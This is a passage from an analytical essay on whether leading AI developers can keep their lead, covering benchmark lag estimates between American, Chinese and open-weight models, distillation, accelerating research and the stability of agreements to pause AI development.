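A simplified example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that whoever deploys first has an 80% chance of winning a prize of 100 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 1,000. Going first is worth 80 minus 200, or −120. Waiting while the other player deploys is worth −200, because the disaster would hit both players. So each player rushes to deploy something that it expects to do harm. Making the disaster worse doesn't change this, because the loss is the same whether a player goes first or second.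 But if the second player could soon build an equally good AI and earn nearly as much, it would have little reason to hurry. Similarly, Tan finds that an agreement to share enough of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy at a loss. His model helps explain why people who believe in a permanent lead would race despite terrible risks, but it isn't evidence that the lead would be permanent, because it assumes so from the start.

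### A lead that policy has to defend

Aschenbrenner is often cited for the claim that a lead of only months could be decisive, but he doesn't think such a lead would last without effort. In his essay series Situational Awareness, he expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Two or three years would then bring at least 20 or 30 years of progress, as in the slowest of Kokotajlo's cases. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but it lost over 3,000 tanks in a 100-hour ground war, while the coalition lost 31.

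The coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them, so the Gulf War shows the value of a lead that an army has already turned into equipment. Aschenbrenner bases his claim about months mainly on capabilities that might need less building. Superhuman hacking could disable a military that lacked superintelligence, and even a limited number of drones could threaten enemy leaders. If he is right about the hacking, the decades that factories took to make full use of electricity are a poor guide to how long a leader in AI would need.

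Some evidence suggests that software capabilities can have effects quickly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that with access to the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic infers that a regime could, within weeks, make military use of a new ability to find such flaws. But fixing bugs in one's own browser is much easier than disabling a foreign army, and we can't infer from one month's work on one program how much resistance hardened military networks would offer.

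But Aschenbrenner also thinks the United States was on course to lose its advantage. He expected that within a few years its better algorithms would be worth as much as a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times larger, and he thought Chinese spies could steal them easily. Skills learned only through practice wouldn't protect the leader for long, he thought, because Chinese engineers already know how to train large models and someone could explain the missing recipe in an hour's call. If China stole the weights of an automated researcher and took fewer precautions, it might even reach superintelligence first. It could also build power stations faster than America. He therefore called for locked-down laboratories and a lead of about two years, because a lead of two months would leave no time to slow down for safety.

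Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 rest on similar reasoning, with more emphasis on chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More computing power lets a developer run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as AI takes over more of the research. In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so Chinese models gain the abilities that American models gain in 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, partly because they use American models in their own research.

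Even the first scenario is less dramatic than the dominance doctrine. The American lead, which Anthropic put at several months or more in May 2026, would grow to one or two years. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. Anthropic expects a lead to reinforce itself, but only after governments have closed the routes followers use to catch up.

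Both camps predict that followers may stop catching up, but different events would count against each view. If a Chinese developer caught up with the Americans after AI had taken over most AI research, those who expect a lead to grow by itself would have to explain why the American lead hadn't. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic could say that the controls had been too weak, and if the lead lasted, they could credit the controls. Followers catching up would count against their view only if governments had already cut off access to chips, distillation and stolen secrets.

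## What the catch-up record shows

The catch-up record consists of three comparisons: between the leading companies, between open-weight and closed models, and between Chinese and American models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access. All three comparisons rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The measured lags differ, partly because the comparisons cover different groups and partly because researchers count the months differently.

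### One company overtaking another

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures a lead as the number of days between the release of a model with the highest score so far and the release of the next model to beat that score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

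Companies can lead for longer than their models do. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to o1, another OpenAI model, so the company led for 194 consecutive days. Developers also release models more often than they used to. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have lately released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days up to 2024. If companies split a year's progress into seven releases instead of two, each model spends less time at the top, even if no rival has come any closer.

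Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, and it recalculates old scores as new results come in. In its May 2026 figures, Google overtook OpenAI in February, with Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.7 points above GPT-5.3 Codex. In its July figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.8 points below, so Google did not overtake OpenAI that month.

The lead changes show that since GPT-4, no company has stayed ahead of all the others for a year. But the companies that have taken the lead are rich and have plenty of chips. The other two comparisons are better evidence about a follower with a tenth of their computing power.

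### Open-weight models against closed ones

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the best model in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far, found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

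The estimated lag depends heavily on how "not significantly better" is defined. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the results, and treats an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

Under the stricter count, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it came out, 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The lag grows by a day for each day without a better open model and drops when one is released, so headlines from a launch week can make followers look closer than they usually are.

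Epoch AI also measured the capability gap, which averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so converting points into months at that rate would give twice the headline figure.

Even the six-month figure could be too low, for two reasons. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares trends on both kinds of benchmark and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private benchmarks can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the scores.

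Government testers can avoid the hosting problem by running the models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American agency, did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would have put it at most two months behind. But on CAISI's own unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower than the older Opus 4.6.

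Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well the same model, GLM-5.2, can attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag depends on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, an older model. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has few such networks.

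A third estimate comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, who used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. The lags for GLM-5.2 then look like this:

| Test | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
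| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |

The same model can therefore be three months behind on one test and seven months behind on another. If the measured gap changes by two or three months between reports by different testers, the change may come only from their choice of test.

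This makes it hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI thinks the lag in cyber has shrunk to 4–7 months, from 6–10 months for the open models of early and mid-2025. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag grew slightly. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis make the boldest claim, that the lag has halved with each era of language models. They divide the history of these models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

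Their method has the advantage of directly measuring the quantity in dispute, how long a follower needs to reach a level the leader already has. But three eras give only three data points, and the last one depends on where the era begins. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, which cuts the catch-up time nearly in half. The drop is smaller if the era begins with GPT-5.2, which came out only weeks after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, because open models needed six months to pass it. The method also counts only leads that have already ended, so if followers are taking unusually long to catch up with a recent model, the delay won't show up until they succeed.

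### Chinese models against American ones

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Over that period, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. More recent scores show a similar gap. In May 2026, Alibaba's closed model Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, just below the 153.4 that Gemini 3 Pro scored six months earlier. The best American model at the time scored 161.3.

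Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months and open-weight models by three or four, even though most of the best open-weight models now come from China. The averages differ partly because the two groups used to differ. The strongest open models of 2023 and mid-2024 included Llama, from the American company Meta, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, which kept the open-weight lag short when China was furthest behind.

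Leading people in Chinese AI don't claim to have caught up with the US. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that in January 2026 Justin Lin, who ran Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent, was more hopeful and thought China could catch up in three to five years. These are opinions, but they deserve some weight because two Chinese AI companies had just raised over a billion dollars on the stock market, and admitting weakness is unlikely to please investors.

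The nine-month lag figure that began to circulate in late 2026 is a forecast, not a measurement. It appears in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware reasons that stricter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation could stretch the lag to as much as nine months.

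The same article credits Epoch AI with finding a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. This appears to refer to Epoch AI's 16 October finding in *Open-weight models*, which covers only cyber capabilities. In September, Epoch AI also found that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. So by autumn there was decent evidence of a six- or seven-month lag on two skills, but rather less evidence for any figure covering AI as a whole.

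According to Qian, many people in Washington nonetheless believe that China is about to catch up because they look at its engineers, power stations and data, or its success in selling and using AI, rather than at what its models can do. They infer that the models must be close behind or soon will be. She also thinks that much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although people point to the famous ones who have gone home to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't train a model without chips. And only about 1.1% of the web is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, text.

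Qian wants to stop people from using China as an argument against any slowdown, and she chooses her examples to suit that aim. But she is right that a large supply of electricity is a reason to think China might catch up one day, if it gets the chips, and not evidence that it already has. She focuses mainly on the next year or so, though, and resources like electricity could matter much more over a decade.

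### How a gap of 3% can last for months

In autumn 2026 Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Mint reports that he used the LiveBench benchmark, which is scored out of 100. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or about 3% of the higher score. Not long afterwards, Tom's Hardware reported that the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, a gap of 28% by the same calculation.

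Neither percentage is a length of time. Suppose that the leader is tested every four months and scores 60, 70, 77 and 79, with the gains slowing because the remaining questions are very hard or have faulty answer keys. The follower always gets the score that the leader got four months earlier. Its score will trail by 14%, then 9%, then about 3%, almost exactly the series that Lea reports, even though it remains four months behind.

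CAISI's method shows why this happens. On its scale, a model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the better model solves half the tasks on a hard test, the other solves 9%. If the better model solves 99% on an easy test, the other solves 91%. The gap is 41 percentage points on the hard test and 8 on the easy one, though the models' abilities are the same in both cases.

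In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a set of school competition problems in mathematics, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. A journalist could truthfully report that GLM-5.2 was 1% behind or 47% behind, depending on the test.

This doesn't fully explain the LiveBench result. A score of 83 leaves some room at the top, and the two models' scores were still close when converted to odds, about 5 to 1 for Anthropic's and 4.3 to 1 for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model may be very good at the kind of task LiveBench contains, either because its developers are skilled or because they trained for such tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps some of its questions and answers secret so that developers can't train for them. It also recently added tests to its index,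 including one that measures how often a model makes things up, and Chinese models do somewhat worse on these. A different choice of tests would have given a smaller gap than 28%.

Converting Lea's 3% into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1 on LiveBench. If that happened in March, DeepSeek was about six months behind in September, and the two sets of figures agree. The estimates in months are the better guide to how long a lead lasts because they are based on such dates. The 3% is more useful to a customer deciding whether the cheaper model is good enough.

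### What benchmark lags leave out

All of these comparisons date a model from when its developer released it or gave testers access. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 had finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that if Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, about 114 days passed before the public got its counterpart, Claude Fable 5. Suppose a leader holds each model back for four months and a follower releases its own at once. If the follower seems four months behind, it is actually eight months behind in the models each has internally. The internal gap matters more for an argument about automated research, because a company can use a model for research without releasing it.

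The lags understate how competitive followers are, partly because they don't account for price. AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others on the simulated networks, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both always solved, it cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These are advertised prices, and a company may be selling at a loss. Still, a follower whose model is five months behind and forty times cheaper could do some kinds of work on a scale that the leader's customers can't afford.

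The leading model is usually more reliable, and average scores hide this advantage. Suppose a job has 32 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 72% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish 38%. Their scores on a test of single steps would differ by only two percentage points. Compounding errors may partly explain why GLM-5.2 did worse on AISI's networks than on AISI's short tasks, though AISI can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of what it was doing. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may outscore it on their own set of benchmarks.

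Finally, a benchmark tests one copy of a model at a time. Kimi K3 topped a well-known coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. Less than two days later, NDTV reports, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it was running out of computing capacity. If AI does the research, the number of copies a developer can run will matter as much as how good each copy is. If one company could run ten times as many copies of an equally good model as another, the two would still get the same score on every benchmark discussed above.

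### The falling cost of matching a model

Followers match the leader's earlier performance with much less computing power than the leader needed. Epoch AI has estimated the computing power used to train many of the models in its index. The ratios below come from dividing those estimates, and the scores are in brackets.

| Earlier model | Later model | Time between releases | Reduction in training computing |
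|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126) | DeepSeek-V3 (133) | 21 months | about 6 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142) | 3 months | about 8 times |
| Grok 4 (147) | Kimi K2.5 (148) | 6½ months | about 86 times |
| GPT-5 (150) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (150) | 8½ months | about 7 times |

If the pace of each pair continued for a full year, the computing needed for a given score would fall about threefold for the GPT-4 pair, about fifteenfold for the GPT-5 pair and several thousandfold for the Grok 4 pair. The Grok 4 figure is not credible. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's model was inefficient for its size, so almost any careful developer would have compared well with it. Epoch AI also calls its computing estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. A sounder estimate would find the least computing that any known model had used to reach a given score by each date, and track how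 that amount fell. Even so, the table is strong evidence that the computing needed falls several-fold within months.

The drop in the computing a follower needs to match last year's best models overstates how quickly the best models are improving, because part of that drop comes from having a leader to learn from. Suppose a follower needs a tenth of the computing, with a factor of three coming from training on the leader's answers and a factor of 3.3 from better methods. The leader can use the better methods, but it has no stronger model to train on. With the same amount of computing as last year, it can therefore get results that would have taken 3.3 times as much with last year's methods, not ten times as much.

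Some of the saving is also smaller than it looks because the table covers only the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their computing for experiments. Followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so even though they know what the leader achieved, they still have to work out how to do it. Leaders have to pay for failed experiments too, and no published figures allow a comparison of the full cost.

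The leader can also use cheaper methods, and with its larger stock of chips it can train a model far better than GPT-5. Falling costs therefore explain why others soon matched GPT-5, but not why the follower is only months behind the leader's newest model.

### Which causes the record can identify

In its essay, Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power might keep up, and whether each would help the poorer developer more than the leader. The first is to invent better methods. DeepSeek has done this repeatedly, but testing new methods also takes computing power, and rich companies can pay for the best researchers. Epoch AI thinks this route may even favour richer companies.

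The second is to copy the leader's methods, through gossip, job changes or working backwards from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors had their own within months. Training DeepSeek-R1 may have taken only a tenth of the computing that o1 took, though the figure for o1 is a guess. But rich companies also read their rivals' papers. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

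Distillation is the only one of the three that Epoch AI expects to help followers much more than leaders. Epoch AI's evidence is patchy, and the effect varies widely between tests. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model on R1's answers, it came within three percentage points of R1 on a mathematics benchmark but fell nine points short on graduate science questions. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, though not ten times less. ChinaTalk's estimate that drafting halves the Chinese lag is similar in size and no more certain.

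Neither estimate follows from the lags themselves, because a follower that distilled heavily and one that invented everything itself could have the same score on the same day. The record does show that followers have caught up within months many times, on public and secret tests, and against a leader with far more chips. Computing power is also unlikely to be all that matters, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 with a seventh of the training compute. Epoch AI's explanation for the steady lag is that the ratio between rich and poor developers' computing power has hardly changed, but it calls this a weak guess.

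In late 2026, the leaders tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time as the rules on renting chips became stricter. If the lag then grew, we could not tell which change was responsible. Artificial Analysis also changed its tests in the same weeks, which could widen the measured gap even if the models stayed the same.

Better data could separate the causes. Developers would have to disclose when each model finished training, how much computing they used for experiments and for the final run, and how much of the training data came from a rival's model. Testers would need to run old and new models on the same secret questions for several years. The most informative cases would be models that outsiders can't query, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. AISI warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict how soon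 open models will match Mythos's jump in hacking ability. If followers match such models as quickly as they matched publicly sold ones, access to the leader's answers can't have been the main reason for their speed, but if they take a year longer, it probably was.

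## How a lead changes when research speeds up

Followers in AI have so far trailed the leaders by a few months, with people still doing most of the research. If AI takes over that work and progress becomes several times faster, a four-month lag could mean a much larger difference in ability, or the lag could shrink to a few weeks. Kokotajlo got this wrong in his 2019 essay, and his later account of the mistake helps explain the problem.

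### Ideas and months

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In his toy model, several projects discover ideas. A project can publish an idea for everyone to use, or hoard it so that rivals have to discover it themselves. A project that can use twice as many ideas finds new ones twice as fast.

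Suppose no project shares its ideas and each project's stock of ideas doubles every year. The leader has 200 ideas and the follower has 100, so the follower is one year behind. A year later they have 400 and 200. The leader's margin has grown from 100 ideas to 200, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

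Real projects share much of what they find, so Kokotajlo also considers a leader that discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research. In the car analogy, this is like a strong wind that supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushes the second car just as hard. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

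In the earlier illustration of his argument, the leader could use 560 innovations after five years and the runner-up 550. The runner-up gained 110 a year, so it was about a month behind. If everyone's research then became ten times as fast, a gap of ten innovations would put the runner-up only three days behind. To keep a one-month lead, the leader would need to be about 100 innovations ahead.

Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the 20th century. He told a reader that the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, because the more widely research is spread among projects, the less likely any of them is to get far ahead. But he still thought that a corporation doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff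 lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead, though he offers no calculation for the 30% figure.

In the car analogy, the time gap depends on when the second car speeds up. Without wind, each car reaches a given speed at the same point on the ramp, so the second car gets there three seconds later. The wind speeds up both cars at the same moment, wherever they are. Similarly, a follower that speeds up only when it reaches the level at which the leader sped up will stay the same number of months behind, while one that speeds up on the same day as the leader will shorten its lag.

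### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A leader gains 14 points a year on an index of ability. A follower improves at the same rate but is four months behind, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models, so it trails by 4.7 points. The leader then automates its research and starts gaining 56 points a year. The follower automates when it reaches the level at which the leader did, and speeds up to the same rate.

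The result depends on how quickly the follower covers those 4.7 points:

| Follower's pace until it automates | New time lead | New capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 14 points a year | 4 months | 18.7 points |
| (b) 56 points a year | 1 month | 4.7 points |
| (c) 35 points a year | 1.6 months | 7.5 points |
| (d) 7 points a year | 8 months | 37.3 points |

In case (a), the leader's automation neither helps nor hinders the follower. The follower takes four months to reach the leader's old level, and the leader gains 18.7 points in that time. In case (b), the follower speeds up at once, perhaps because the leader sells its automated researcher to anyone. In case (c), the follower can use the leader's AI for only some of its research. In case (d), the leader has stopped releasing the models the follower had been learning from, and the follower's pace falls by half.

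A simple rule gives the new time lead. When the leader automates, the follower trails by its old pace times the old time lead. Dividing this gap by the follower's new pace gives the time it needs to cover it:

new time lead = old time lead × (follower's old pace ÷ follower's new pace)

In case (c), the new time lead is 4 × 14 ÷ 35, or 1.6 months. The leader's new pace affects only the capability gap, which equals that pace times the new time lead. If the leader moved at 112 points a year instead of 56, the follower in case (a) would still need four months to reach the leader's old level, but the gap would be 37.3 points by then.

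So a faster leader does not lengthen its lead in months unless the follower slows down, as in case (d), or gains less speed from automating than the leader did. Suppose the follower in case (a) had too few chips to gain more than 28 points a year after automating. It would then need eight months to reach the leader's current level. A year later, it would need 20 months to reach the level the leader had by then.

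A fourfold speed-up is modest compared with some forecasts. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo, considers AI that multiplies the research workforce by 1,000, with every AI worker as productive as the best human researchers. The group estimates that progress would become only 25 times as fast, because researchers would run short of computing power to test their ideas. If the index in the example rose 25 times as fast, a four-month lag would be worth 117 points.

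The group's own scenario resembles case (a). In it, China steals American methods and weights but stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028.

### When progress keeps accelerating

In the worked example, research speeds up only once. If each improvement makes the next one come faster, a fixed lag can be worth more and more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, starts from a common equation for this kind of feedback:

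dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into improvement. If r is 0, ability grows by the same amount every month. If r is 1, it grows exponentially, as in Kokotajlo's toy model when every project hoards. If r is greater than 1, doubling the AI's ability more than doubles its rate of improvement, and the curve diverges, rising to infinity in a finite time.

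If dA/dt = A², where k is 1 and r is 2, ability equals 1 divided by the time left until the curve diverges. A follower that is always four months behind on the same path has four more months left than the leader. When the leader has 12 months left, the follower has 16, so the leader is 16/12, or about 1.33, times as able as the follower. The leader is twice as able when it has four months left, and five times as able when it has one month left.

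A fixed lead in time can become a growing lead in ability even if ability never becomes infinite. If ability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind always has half the leader's ability. If the doubling time falls to two months and then to one, the same four-month lead makes the leader four times and then 16 times as able. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an example of growth with a shrinking doubling time, dA/dt = A log A, where A is ability. This growth outpaces every exponential, but ability remains finite at any given time. The paper also predicts that self-improving AI will widen the gap to a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

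No real AI could follow the A² curve all the way up. Its ability may have an upper limit, and each round of improvement takes time, because people or AI systems have to design, train and deploy the next system. The paper calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that the curve can diverge only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a round could never take less than two months, a leader one month from the point where the curve diverges couldn't finish another round before then, and might never gain its fivefold advantage.

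Human population growth shows how growth can depart from such a curve. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is the equation above with r equal to 2. But according to a Coefficient Giving essay on long-run growth, the pattern has changed in about the last century, and women in most of the world now have fewer children even as living standards rise.

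If the leader's progress slows, the follower can close the gap in ability while staying four months behind. If the leader hit a permanent ceiling, the follower would reach it four months later. The leader would have to use its advantage before then to make it last, as in Bostrom's example of two overlapping takeoffs.

### How long it takes to catch a leader that stops

The follower in these examples retraces the leader's path. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a follower that also learns from the leader. Gan asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. If one secretly resumes, the other must have time to respond.

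Gan therefore distinguishes two meanings of a time lead. One is the lag that benchmarks measure, which he calls the calendar lag. The other is the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. A country needs to know its catch-up time to decide whether it can risk pausing.

In his model, the follower progresses through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. Suppose its own research adds 1 point a month and learning from the leader closes 10% of the gap. If the follower is 40 points behind, it gains 1 + 4 = 5 points a month. If the leader also gains 5 points a month, the gap stays at 40 points, and the follower stays eight months behind.

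If the leader now stops improving, the follower needs about 16 months to catch up, not eight, because it has less to learn as it gets closer. By the time it is 10 points behind, it gains only 2 points a month.

In Gan's main example, the calendar lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months. He based both numbers on the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and they are judgements rather than measurements. His model fits these numbers only if the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. In a simpler version of the model, with the same catch-up time, the share would be 94% if the lag were four months and 58% if it were eight. Gan has therefore shown how heavily a follower would have to depend on the leader for catching up to take twice as long as the lag, but not that it would take that long.

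In the same model, suppose both countries' own research becomes four times as fast, so that the leader gains 20 points a month and the follower gains 4 from its own work. If the follower still closes 10% of the gap each month, the gap will grow towards 160 points. At that distance the follower also gains 20 points a month (4 + 16) and is still eight months behind. For the lag to fall to two months, the follower would also have to learn from the leader four times as fast.

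Kokotajlo had made a similar point about leaks and spying in 2019. When a reader of his review raised it again, he agreed that it made a decisive lead more likely than in earlier periods of accelerating progress, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

### A lead that shrinks during a pause

Gan's main result concerns a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower could catch up if it secretly resumed, because the extra chips would speed up its research. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. Anyone who judged the lead only by the capability gap, which stays constant during the pause,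 would miss this change.

The more alike the rivals are, the less time the leader has. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, even if it learned nothing from the leader. It would need less than six months because the leader had fewer chips when it made the same progress. If the two countries are equally capable when the pause begins, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately, and the question becomes how far ahead it must get to gain a decisive advantage.

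A shorter catch-up time makes an agreement to pause harder to keep. When countries have less time to respond to cheating, they must monitor each other more closely to deter it, and eventually the monitoring costs one of them more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much.

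Gan chose the costs and benefits in this example for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. His finding that the available time shrinks is more robust, since it held when he varied how much computing power the follower had, what each side stood to gain and how large a lead would be decisive. But it depends on the stock of chips growing, so an agreement that also froze computing power would avoid the problem.

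### Whether power follows time or ability

Gan's model also shows that the benefit of cheating on a pause depends on why a lead matters. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader doesn't respond. The follower overtakes the leader, but once the pause ends, the leader pulls ahead again and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The cheating achieves nothing if only the first country to build such AI gains power, but it may be decisive if being ahead for a while is valuable in itself.

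Someone asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to take over the world would depend on a lead in ideas rather than time. He answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that power comes from a lead in time, but that the lead needed for a takeover gets shorter as progress speeds up.

Together, these assumptions already imply that a leader's power depends on how far its ideas are ahead of its rivals'. If a takeover needed a 30-year lead at the old pace and needs a three-year lead when progress is ten times as fast, the leader needs the same extra progress in both cases, which is 30 years' worth at the old pace. When every project hoards its research, a three-year lead stays three years long, and at the faster pace it contains all the extra progress needed. When most research is public, a leader that starts with three years' worth of extra progress at the old pace ends up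 with only slightly more. That is still far short of 30 years' worth, so measuring leads in ideas doesn't save the original argument.

A leader that has to build weapons needs a long enough lead in time, while hacking may depend more on how much better its AI is on the day of the attack. If the follower in the worked example speeds up as soon as the leader does, the leader keeps its initial 4.7-point capability gap, and gaps of that size haven't let anyone dominate rivals so far. If the follower can speed up only after reaching the leader's old level, the gap grows to 18.7 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index. Nobody knows how much of an advantage such a gap would give between much more capable systems.

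Economic power depends more on relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes economies whose growth rates rise as they get larger, as in the A² example. If they neither trade nor copy from each other, the largest will eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. If they all grew exponentially at the same rate, each country's share would stay the same.

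Trade changes the result because the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, and the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. To pull away, America would need more than half of the world's output. The post suggests that leading in AI could achieve this, since a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take the American share to about 70%. The post acknowledges that this is speculative, and most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed up growth much. Other countries might also keep up by copying American technology. Even if the leader's AI became many times as capable as its rivals', its economic lead might not grow in proportion.

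### What would settle the matter

The worked example suggests a way to tell when followers speed up. If they speed up only when they reach the level at which the leader did, their lag in months will stay the same while the gap in points grows. If they speed up on the same day as the leader, the gap will stay the same while the lag shrinks.

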